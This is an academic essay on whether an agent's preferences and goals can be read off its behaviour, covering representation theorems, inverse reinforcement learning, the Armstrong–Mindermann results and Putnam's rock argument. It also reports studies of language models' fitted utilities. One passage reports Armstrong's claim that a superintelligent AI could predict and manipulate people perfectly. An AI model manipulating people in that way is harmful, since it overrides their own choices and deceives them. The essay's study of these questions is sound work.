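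An umbrella doesn't satisfy this requirement, since it is worth more when it rains. The table shows two ways to interpret someone's choice to take an umbrella.

| | Even-odds reading: rain | Even-odds reading: dry | Expects-rain reading: rain | Expects-rain reading: dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility with umbrella | 8 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Utility without umbrella | 0 | 10 | 0 | 25 |

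On both readings, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 and leaving it has 5. On the even-odds reading, she thinks rain is as likely as not, and the umbrella matters slightly more to her in rain than in dry weather. On the expects-rain reading, she is fairly sure it will rain, but the umbrella matters three times as much to her in dry weather as in rain. We get from one reading to the other by multiplying each state's probability by some factor and dividing every utility in that state by the same factor. For instance, rain becomes 1.6 times as likely, so a utility of 8 in rain becomes 5. This leaves the expected utility of every act unchanged, because expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities.

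Savage could reply that we should describe the consequences more fully, for example as "staying dry under an umbrella in a downpour". The value of such a consequence wouldn't depend on the weather, because the description includes the weather. But Savage's framework also requires the agent to rank an act that has this consequence in every state, including states without rain, and nobody could perform that act.

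A more practical reply is to look at her evidence. If she has just read a forecast that gives rain an 80% chance, it is more plausible that she expects rain. This reply again relies on charity, and it uses facts beyond her choices. Meacham and Weisberg point out in *Rejecting Representationalism* that someone could satisfy all the axioms and maximise expected utility, yet differ from the standard representation because her utilities depend on the state of the world. The theorist gets a unique answer partly by excluding such people in advance.

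### Representing an agent and describing her

The umbrella example changes the numbers but keeps the rule that people maximise expected utility. Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that we can change the rule too. In his example, we replace each probability p with a degree of belief b = 9p + 1, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. The agent then ranks acts by

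Σ b(s)u(s) − Σ u(s),

where s ranges over the states and u(s) is the utility of the act's result in that state. This is always nine times the expected utility, so it puts every act in the same order.

On the even-odds reading of the umbrella example, rain and dry weather now each have a degree of belief of 5.5. Taking the umbrella scores 44 + 22 − 12 = 54, and leaving it scores 55 − 10 = 45. These degrees of belief break the laws of probability because they add up to 11. It is certain to be either rainy or dry, and certainty is 10. We cannot tell from the agent's preferences whether she has probabilities and maximises expected utility, or has these other degrees of belief and follows the other rule.

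Zynda responded by counting as real only what all such representations share. On his view, it can be a fact that Ann thinks rain more likely than a strike, but not that she thinks it twice as likely. *Realism and representations in decision theory* extends his example and examines when two representations say the same thing in different ways. The choice between such representations is only a choice of wording, but if two representations describe different psychologies, a person's preferences alone don't determine which psychology she has.

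Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda gives up too much. If you could win a prize by betting either that 2 + 2 = 4 or that George W. Bush is an alien, you would choose immediately. If you had to bet either that Bush is an alien or that Dick Cheney is, you would probably have to think about it. The natural explanation is that the gap in your confidence is huge in the first case and tiny in the second, but on Zynda's view such gaps have no size. His view also makes it meaningless to say that one person is more confident of something than another is.

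They also reject the broader idea that we can learn someone's beliefs and utilities from a representation theorem. We could represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't a human teller. Similarly, if Sherlock Holmes somehow acquired all of Moriarty's beliefs and utilities but kept his own preferences, the theorem would wrongly assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before.

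Meacham and Weisberg object that defining a person's utilities as the numbers in the theorem doesn't match the ordinary notion of desire. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could count these choices as maximising utility by saying that people get a special pleasure from a bargain on groceries, but if utility has to include every habit and impulse that affects a choice, it is only the part of preference that belief doesn't explain, and it becomes trivially true that people maximise it.

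An interpretivist could ask what Holmes's change of mind consists in if he still makes every choice as he did before. Meacham and Weisberg can answer that beliefs and desires are connected with emotion, perception and memory as well as preferences, so the altered Holmes would presumably fear and be surprised by different things. This seems right to me, but a complete physical description would include those reactions and how long he deliberates, as well as his choices. The case therefore shows that choices alone don't determine utilities, but leaves open whether all the physical facts together do.

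### Redescribing the outcomes

All these derivations take the list of outcomes for granted. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome showed how much depends on that list. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences seem to form a cycle, which would violate transitivity.

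Maurice can reply that staying at home is two different outcomes, restful if he has turned down Rome and shameful if he has turned down mountaineering. He then ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering. This ranking is not circular.

But the same move works for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she prefers. After three exchanges she has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer. If we count owning A after three exchanges as a different outcome from owning A at the start, however, she has bought something she wanted. If there is no limit on how finely we can divide outcomes, any behaviour is compatible with transitivity, and we learn nothing about someone from the fact that her choices fit a utility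 function.

Broome's solution was to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether an outcome involves cowardice might be such a difference, while the number of times a stamp has changed hands probably isn't. An interpreter then has to know which preferences are reasonable before she can tell whether someone's choices are consistent. The facts that determine what someone prefers therefore include facts about reasons, as they do in Williams's theory.

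We could instead divide outcomes according to what the agent cares about. This avoids judging whether his concerns are reasonable, but it assumes we already know what they are, which the derivation was supposed to tell us. Davidson's view of transitivity suggests a different reply. He compared preference to length, and argued that we must interpret "preferred to" as transitive, just as we must interpret "longer than" that way. Redescribing Maurice's outcomes would then be a normal part of interpreting him. But this reply still needs some limit on redescription, because otherwise the stamp collector would be as easy to interpret as Maurice.

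Some redescriptions can also be tested. If Maurice stays at home because a storm has closed the mountains, he should feel no shame and be happier than if he had turned the trip down. Inventing a new outcome for every choice yields no such prediction.

### Worlds, experiences and propositions

Another question is what counts as an outcome. One proposal is that people can only care about their own future experiences, since everything they know about the world reaches them through their minds. Peter de Blanc argues in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) that this confuses the mind doing the calculating with the future minds it predicts. Ann does the calculation in her head, but she can take account of any feature of the futures she considers, such as how many people are alive in them.

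A commenter on de Blanc's post offered a test. Your friend is dying, and you can choose between two pills. Pill A cures him but convinces you for life that he died. Pill B lets him die but convinces you that he is well and living far away. Most people would presumably choose pill A, which suggests that they care about the friend and not only about their own experiences. Another commenter's defence of the proposal suggests a different explanation, that someone might choose pill A for the satisfaction of being a person who saves a friend at that moment. Here again, the choice supports one utility function over another only if we limit how outcomes may be described.

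In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agency, describes a view he calls reductive. On this view, an outcome is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function is a computable rule that assigns a number to each configuration. To prefer tea to coffee, Ann would need a rule for finding tea in any possible arrangement of matter.

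Requiring a utility function to be computable also rules out some simple desires. An agent might want someone to press a certain button, no matter when. In a universe that lasts forever, a computation that checks the history step by step can confirm that someone has pressed the button, but it can never confirm that nobody will. So no computable rule assigns 1 to every history in which someone presses the button and 0 to every history in which nobody does.

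Demski prefers the framework that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which assigns utilities to propositions, such as that Ann has tea. If A and B can't both be true, their utilities must satisfy

U(A or B) = [p(A)U(A) + p(B)U(B)] / [p(A) + p(B)].

The utility of a disjunction is therefore an average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. The framework lets us divide any proposition into more specific ones without ever reaching a most specific one. This means it doesn't need complete worlds, so Ann can prefer tea to coffee without having any view about particles.

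The drawback of this framework is a weaker uniqueness result. Suppose someone thinks a bill is equally likely to pass or fail, and gives passing a utility of 1 and failing a utility of −1. Her preferences fit equally well if she gives passing a probability of 0.75 and a utility of 2/3, and failing a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −2. The average utility is 0 in both cases, and a matching adjustment to the rest of her attitudes preserves her whole ranking, provided that all her original utilities are above −2. So preferences may not even determine which of two things someone thinks is more likely, which Zynda had counted among the real facts.

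The Jeffrey–Bolker framework removes the need to define Ann's utilities over physical states, but it assumes that we know which propositions she has attitudes towards. Any indeterminacy in the content of her thoughts therefore carries over to her utilities.

### Choices, mental states or dispositions

Defining preferences as choices seems to avoid the problem of content, but the definition can fail when people don't know exactly what they are choosing between. Samuelson, who was considering consumers who do know, showed that the standard theory of consumer demand needs only one restriction on behaviour: if someone selects one batch of goods over another, he doesn't also select the second over the first. The philosopher Francesco Guala gives an example of the problem in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli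 because he thinks Vesuvio is closed. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it, so the two men make the same choice with opposite preferences.

We could distinguish Tony from Vincent by including their beliefs, but beliefs are psychological notions of the kind the behavioural definition was meant to eliminate. Deriving the beliefs from behaviour brings back Davidson's problem of two unknowns. Guala therefore separates the strong claim that preferences are patterns of choice from the weaker claim that choices are evidence of preferences. The weaker claim is plausible, but it doesn't specify what preferences are.

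The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a behavioural reading in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that standard economic models make predictions only about choices, so facts about the brain can't refute them. On this reading, saying that someone maximises a utility function means only that her choices have a certain structure. The philosopher Johanna Thoma replies to cases like Tony's in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She concedes that economists need to know something about his beliefs to describe his options, but argues that his preferences can still be patterns in how he chooses between them. Tony thought Vesuvio was closed, so eating there wasn't one of his options.

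Thoma's reply preserves the behavioural reading with only modest drawbacks for economics, but it creates a bigger problem for the objectivity of preferences. Tony's choices now reveal his preferences only after someone has settled how he sees his options, and his movements don't settle that.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, holds that preferences are mental evaluations that explain choices together with beliefs. Franz Dietrich and Christian List also think preferences are mental. They hold that a state's role is at least part of what makes it mental, and that preferences have the role of motivating action. Guala reports that they treat this role as a sign of a mental state rather than all there is to one, because mental states may have features that only their owner can observe. If so, two systems could choose alike in every situation and still differ in whether they have preferences.

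Guala rejects both readings. He thinks preferences are dispositions to choose, which depend on beliefs and can have very different causes in different systems. He compares "preference" to abstract concepts such as force in physics and fitness in biology. Circular preferences, for example, can have different causes. A person choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments may prefer the first to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. A committee can have the same circular preferences if its three members rank the boxes 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 and settle each pair by majority vote. Psychology could explain the person's circular preferences, but the committee's come from its voting procedure.

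On Guala's account, a preference can be a physical fact about each system even if the kind of physical state differs between systems. The account also explains why economists can apply one theory to people, firms and committees. But because the dispositions depend on beliefs, the account doesn't remove the trade-off in the umbrella example. Someone who takes an umbrella has the same disposition on both readings, and we could learn how much she cares about the weather only by knowing her beliefs.

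Experiments on language models have tested whether coherent choices show that a system has a utility function that guides it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted utilities to the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, and answers to open-ended questions named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models had developed value systems. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 of these outcomes, ranging from worse to better, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. Models almost always preferred the better of two versions, but on average, in only 59.5% of the comparison series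 did the preference for the outcome over the alternative never dip as the outcome improved. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. This test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure, and the models' choices did mostly track the improvements. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models write better when an outcome they prefer is at stake. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their writing won a competition. Blind judges preferred the writing done for a high-utility outcome to that done for a low-utility one only 51.2% of the time, which is about chance, although direct appeals for effort improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. So a utility function can predict a system's stated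 choices very well without any sign that it motivates the system's other work, though the result might also occur if the models didn't take the sponsor's promise seriously.

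## Why the same behaviour fits many different goals

Experiments like these record only some of a system's choices. To see whether a complete record would settle what the system wants, suppose we know where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which events count as its inputs and which as its actions. Suppose we also know its policy, which is how it would act after every possible history of inputs, including histories that never occur.

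Researchers who try to infer goals from a policy use two further terms. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. It works like a utility function applied one step at a time, since the rewards along a history add up to the value of that history. A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and so describes how well or badly a system pursues its goals. A grandmaster and a beginner who both want to win at chess share a reward function, but the grandmaster's planner turns it into better moves.

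### A machine with two buttons

A machine's whole policy is to press the left button whenever a light is red and the right button whenever it is green. Several combinations of reward function and planner produce this policy.

| Reading | Reward for the button it presses | Reward for the other button | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | Press the button with the higher reward |
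| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Press the button with the lower reward |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Press left on red and right on green, whatever the rewards are |

If we interpret the machine as a maximiser, its preferences are always satisfied. If we interpret it as a minimiser, they never are, and someone who wished to help it would swap its wires. If we interpret it as following a fixed rule, it has no preferences to satisfy. Watching the machine for longer can't show which interpretation is right, because all three fit every press it has made or ever would make.

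Mixed readings are also possible. For example, perhaps the machine wants to press left whatever the colour, and does so competently on red but makes a mistake on green. We usually describe people this way, though it sounds far-fetched for a machine. We say that the man in the dim kitchen wanted sugar and put salt in his coffee by mistake.

### Inferring rewards when the planner is known

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Researchers usually make this manageable by assuming a planner, a model of how people turn rewards into actions. Many assume that people are noisily rational, meaning the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If someone values pressing left 1 unit more than pressing right, she presses left about 73% of the time, and a researcher who observes that frequency can infer the difference in value.

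Even then, the answer isn't unique. Some of the remaining freedom is harmless, such as adding the same number to every reward. But another kind of change alters what the agent seems to care about. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its general form:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s).

Here r(s, a) is the original reward for action a in situation s, p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′, and the sum runs over all situations s′. The discount factor β makes later rewards count for less, and h can assign any number to each situation. The new reward function adds a bonus when the agent reaches a situation and subtracts it when she leaves. The bonuses cancel along every route, apart from an amount that depends only on where she starts, so her best choices stay the same.

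Suppose Ann gets a reward of 2 for staying at home and 10 for reaching a café, which she can only get to through a park. We could give her no reward for entering the park, or we could give her 4 for entering it and 6, rather than 10, for walking on to the café. If we ignore discounting, the whole walk is worth 10 either way, so she chooses it over staying at home.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that no amount of data removes this ambiguity while the environment stays fixed. Changing the environment can remove it. If someone locks the gate between the park and the café, Ann stays at home on the first account but sits in the park on the second, because 4 is more than 2. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses this remedy in games, where the learner's moves change the other player's environment.

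### Inferring the planner as well

The two-button machine presents a worse problem because we don't know its planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) analysed this case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function.

One possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. It fits a person's behaviour whatever her reward function is, so her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function until we assume something about how she plans. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, since a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce her behaviour there too.

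Armstrong and Mindermann then used regret to measure how badly a helper could go wrong by acting on the wrong reward function. Regret is the gap between the best total reward available and the total the helper achieves. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

We can see why if a helper presses one of two buttons, left or right, on the machine's behalf, with rewards between −1 and 1. If the helper presses left, the machine may value left at −1 and right at 1, which gives a regret of 2, the worst possible. If the helper tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 under both that reward function and the opposite one. No other strategy does better under both, because lowering the expected regret under one raises it by the same amount under the other.

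### Why simplicity doesn't decide

Any finite set of observations fits countless hypotheses, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this rule does not select the right planner and reward function. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and argued that the strange pairs in the table are at least as simple as the sensible ones.

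Running a planner on its reward function gives us the policy, so a short program for the pair would also give us a short program for the policy. This means no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. All three pairs in the table come close to this lower limit. To build the maximiser, for example, we take a program for the policy and add a few lines that give 1 to whatever action the policy selects and 0 to everything else, then a few more that pick the action with the highest reward. If the shortest program for a person's policy took a billion bits and the extra lines took 500, no compatible pair could be more than trivially shorter than this one.

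A second result is that opposite rewards can produce the same behaviour. Starting with the planner and reward function that seem right for some woman, with her ordinary human biases built into the planner, we can reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner reverse them back before it does anything else. The two reversals cancel, so the policy is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she pursues happiness with the usual human failings or pursues misery and keeps failing in ways that make her happy.

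Both results assume a reasonable programming language, one that can express these small operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conceded that someone could rig a language so that the sensible pair had the shortest code. They also considered measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and sketched a proof that these measures don't rule out the strange pairs either.

Armstrong and Mindermann's third claim was that the sensible pair is more complex than the strange ones, for which they gave reasons but no proof. One reason came from an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account has to include how much of each price reflects this bias and how much reflects what the person wants, and why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree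 about how to interpret behaviour. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that a sensible pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy, including information about the culture and personality of whoever proposes it.

The disagreements show that interpreters add something, but they do not show that all of it comes from the interpreters themselves. A person's brain contains information that her policy lacks, such as how she arrives at a price. An interpreter who studied that process might discover how large the bias is. Even if the third claim were false, the first two would imply that simplicity cannot single out one interpretation.

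### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour must add assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They called these normative assumptions. One example is noisy rationality, which suits people poorly because it assumes that mistakes are random. Under this assumption, someone who makes the same mistake every day will seem to want its result. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a small set of better assumptions would let researchers infer the rest from data. They also argued that people must already share some normative assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others act irrationally.

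Armstrong later proposed a more detailed programme. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* says it starts from partial preferences, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another within the mental model a person was using at the time. The programme sorts these into levels, with preferences about preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down into one utility function. If people really have such mental models, their partial preferences are facts about them. But the procedure for combining those preferences is a choice, and a different procedure could give the same person a different utility function.

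Armstrong and Mindermann also described their first theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. I think this comparison confuses a psychological question, such as whether a man wants another drink, with a moral one, such as whether anyone ought to give him one. Hume's point applies to the psychological question only if ascribing a want to the man already involves judging what would be reasonable for him to want. Davidson and Williams hold something like that, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

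### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong drew a stronger conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019). He held that an agent's having certain preferences is an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He modelled this view on Dennett's intentional stance, but people adopt Dennett's stance to predict behaviour, whereas they adopt Armstrong's to find out what someone wants so that they can satisfy it. Predicting someone's behaviour doesn't guarantee finding out what they want, since every compatible pair predicts equally well. According to Armstrong, a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and it "would not be wrong."

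He argued that preferences still seem like facts because of empathy. Humans evolved an ability to understand other people by modelling them on themselves, and it evolved together with their goals and their ideas about their goals. Humans find this ability easy to use, and it gives decent predictions, but he argued that this is a fact about humans. People once thought "Thor is angry" was a simple explanation of lightning because they find anger easy to imagine, although a full account of anger is far more complex than the theory of electromagnetism.

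People's agreement about each other's preferences is weak evidence that those preferences are real facts, because people share instincts and habits of interpretation. But sharing an instinct doesn't make their judgments mistaken. For example, people share an evolved ability to judge which of two sticks is longer, and the sticks do differ in length.

A critic who discussed the post with Armstrong compared preferences with temperature. A temperature scale can rise or fall with heat, and neither kind is simpler. Anders Celsius's original scale put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100. Whichever scale we use, there is still a fact about which of two cups is hotter. The critic argued that the arbitrary choices in building a reward function likewise belong to the model and don't make the preferences themselves subjective.

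The comparison works only if something other than the numbers fixes the direction. For temperature, the direction is fixed by heat flowing from the hotter cup to the colder one. The obvious counterpart for preferences is that a system steers towards what it wants. If we adopt that as a definition, the maximiser and the minimiser in the table become two descriptions of the same machine. But that definition also implies that people never make systematic mistakes, and that the man in the kitchen wants salty coffee. To allow for mistakes, we need a more complicated definition, and Armstrong would ask what makes one such definition correct.

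The critic also objected that people are physical systems, not programs drawn at random. If we saw Thor hurling lightning, an angry god would become the best explanation. The proof concerns only mathematical functions, so anyone who claims that incompetently pursuing misery is an equally simple explanation of a physical person's behaviour would still have to show this for brains. This seems a fair limit on the result. The result applies when we know only a person's policy, and it leaves open what we could learn from how she produces that policy.

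The two also disagreed about preferences in the everyday sense. The critic held that he objectively prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually wrong. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer wouldn't ascribe any particular preferences to us, and that having preferences in a subjective sense is enough. The critic then asked about an observer who fully understood conscious experience. He argued that preferring something roughly means liking it more, and that there is an objective fact about what he likes. Armstrong's earlier reply covers observers without human empathy, but it doesn't explain why an observer who knew exactly how each experience felt would still be free to choose which preferences to ascribe.

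### Ascribing beliefs and goals together

If the interpreter can choose the system's beliefs as well as its goals and level of competence, even more interpretations fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes cases where an assumption about one unknown helps to identify the other. If we assume that a serving player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, we can infer from her play what she expects to happen. Without some such assumption, we again face Davidson's problem of two unknowns. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the result that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, and studies what actions remain possible given that uncertainty.

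McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, asked which systems an interpreter can describe as perfectly rational when she may ascribe any beliefs she likes. She represents the system's supposed beliefs as an imaginary environment, which needn't resemble the real one. At each step in this environment, an event called success may occur. The system never observes this event, but its supposed goal is to make it happen at least once. The ascription is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to achieve this goal in the imaginary environment.

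McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) found in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every system has at least one permissible ascription of goals and beliefs. The easiest way to see this is to consider an environment they call "doom", where success never occurs. Every policy has no chance of success there, so every policy is among the best. We could therefore describe a repeatedly tossed coin as an ideally rational agent that believes its situation is hopeless.

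That description fits every system, so it doesn't help predict what any of them will do. A stricter test is whether the system's policy is the single best policy for some environment. If it is, an interpreter who knew that environment could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy passes this test if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves an action to chance.

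The proof that every deterministic policy passes constructs an environment for each policy. At each step, the environment sends the system a random input and gives it a 3/4 chance of success. But if the system ever departs from the policy, the environment turns into doom. For the two-button machine, a single wrong press would forfeit all later chances of success. The machine never presses the wrong button, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A machine whose first press is wrong gets only one chance, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. A machine that goes wrong later gets more chances, but they could all fail, so its probability of success is still below 1.

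The proof that no other policy passes depends on averages. Suppose a machine presses left with probability 0.6 at some point, and its chance of success is 0.8 if it presses left and 0.5 if it presses right. Its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, so always pressing left would do better. If both buttons were equally good, always pressing left would do as well as mixing. Either way, the random policy isn't the only best one.

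The result changes if we compare a system only with others that share its limitations. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about a driver who passes a series of identical exits, wants to leave at the second and can't remember whether he has passed any. If he exits with probability q each time, he succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1/2. So among drivers without memory, the only optimal policy is to choose at random with even odds.

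McGregor and colleagues showed that requiring a system's supposed beliefs to change rationally over time doesn't exclude any ascriptions, however odd, when we compare the system with all possible policies. If an ascription is permissible now, an updated version of it is permissible after the next input and action. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, except that the system also has to reason as if it hasn't succeeded yet, which makes sense because its actions no longer matter once it has.

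These theorems allow far more freedom than the representation theorems for expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves open only the zero point and unit of utility, whereas these theorems permit ascriptions that can differ completely in character. McGregor and colleagues point out that this is a problem for attempts to distinguish agents from mere devices by their behaviour alone.

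They also admit that their framework determines whether an ascription is consistent with a policy but doesn't rank the consistent ones. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain an animal's behaviour by saying it believes any other behaviour would be fatal to its goal, and they suspect that a theory of limited rationality might explain what is wrong with such descriptions. The framework therefore leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others.

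### From many descriptions to no fact

These theorems show only that a policy is compatible with many goals. It doesn't follow that there is no fact about what a system wants, because compatibility is a very weak requirement. For any room and any number, some mathematical function assigns that number to the room, yet the room still has a definite temperature. To show that there is no fact, one would have to argue that nothing makes one of the compatible goals the right one to ascribe. McGregor and colleagues don't claim this. They study when a system behaves as if it were an agent, and they take no position on whether being a real agent requires something more.

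In a close parallel, physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. They could instead write the whole history into the laws and leave the initial conditions blank, and the total description would be almost as short as the shortest possible description of that history. But few people would call the result a law of nature, because it implies that the same history would have followed from any starting point.

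The fixed-rule reading similarly implies that the machine would press the same buttons whatever its rewards were. We can't tell from its policy whether this is true, but we might be able to tell from its mechanism. Imagine two machines with the policy in the table. One has a wire running from each colour sensor to a button. The other stores a voltage for each combination of colour and button, compares the two voltages for the colour it detects, and presses the button with the higher one. If an engineer swaps the stored voltages, the second machine starts pressing right on red. The first machine stores nothing she could swap. So it is reasonable to regard the first as following a fixed rule and the second as choosing by a score, even though they behave identically when left alone.

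Even after we open the case, we can interpret the second machine in more than one way. We could treat a high voltage as a large reward, which makes the machine a maximiser, or as a large penalty, which means it always chooses the larger penalty. The engineer's intervention also counts as a change in the machine's rewards only if we treat the stored voltages as part of the machine. If we treat them as inputs, the policy already specifies what the machine does when they change, so the intervention doesn't help us identify its goal.

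Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a human version of this problem. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two desires rank winning and losing in opposite orders, but combined with different beliefs about Bob's cards, they lead to the same action in this hand.

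If Alice ran on a computer program, we might find the answer in the code. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. We could also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that interpreting people's behaviour in other situations already relies on many normative assumptions.

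*Learning human preferences*, a later post, distinguishes knowledge of an agent's inputs and outputs ("black-box" knowledge) from knowledge of the mechanism inside. The theorems in this section concern only the first kind, so how a system works, how it came to exist, or what, if anything, it feels might still determine its preferences. But knowing more about the mechanism may not be enough. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and gives the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. In Alice's case, we can read her preferences from the code only if the variable named as her chance of winning really represents that chance. A brain has no variable names, so we would first need to know what its states represent.

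## Whether physics settles where an agent begins and what its states represent

Physics doesn't specify what the states of a brain represent. It also doesn't specify which matter makes up the agent, which events are its inputs, or which of its movements are actions. The theorems about policies assumed that the agent, its inputs and its actions were already given. An interpreter who hopes to find a system's goal by looking inside it has to identify all three first, and then map the system's physical states to what they represent. If the facts don't constrain that mapping, looking inside is pointless, because she could find any goal she liked.

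### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the physical facts put almost no limit on which computations a system can be said to carry out. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system, meaning one affected by its surroundings, realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which.

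Putnam assumed that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it slightly. We can then collect all the total states a rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:01, call the collection r1, and define r2, r3 and r4 in the same way for the next three minutes, with no overlap. Suppose an automaton has two states, "too cold" and "too hot", each of which always leads to the other. If we define "too cold" as being in r1 or r3, and "too hot" as being in r2 or r4, the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order. If we group the same four collections differently, the rock realises an automaton that cycles through three states.

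| Minute | State of the rock | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | r1 | too cold | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | r2 | too hot | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | r3 | too cold | C |
| 12:03–12:04 | r4 | too hot | A |

A rock can't realise an automaton that presses buttons, because it doesn't press any. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam made the narrower claim that any system with the right inputs and outputs realises every automaton that has them. This is the claim that matters for preferences. Of the two button-pressing machines discussed earlier, one had a wire from each colour sensor to a button, and the other compared stored voltages. If Putnam was right, the wired machine also realises the automaton that compares scores, and an engineer who opens both machines learns nothing about their goals that she hadn't already learned from their behaviour.

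The philosopher John Searle came to a similar conclusion about computation. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. His deeper argument, which he thought would survive any stricter definition of computation, was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", as he put it in The New York Review of Books. A computer manipulates symbols, but being a symbol isn't a physical property like mass or charge, because a voltage is a 1 only if somebody treats it as one.

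### What a real implementation requires

In reply, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam had matched the automaton's states to a single stretch of the rock's history, but needed to match the automaton's rule, which also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:01, it might have gone from r1 into a state outside all four collections, so "too cold" doesn't reliably lead to "too hot". Putnam's mapping also assigns nothing to any states of the automaton that don't come up on a particular run.

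Chalmers then found that a system can easily meet these two demands. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that runs through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial settings give an interpreter spare sequences of states to assign to the parts of the automaton that the actual run misses. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, and a mark on a rock could serve as the dial.

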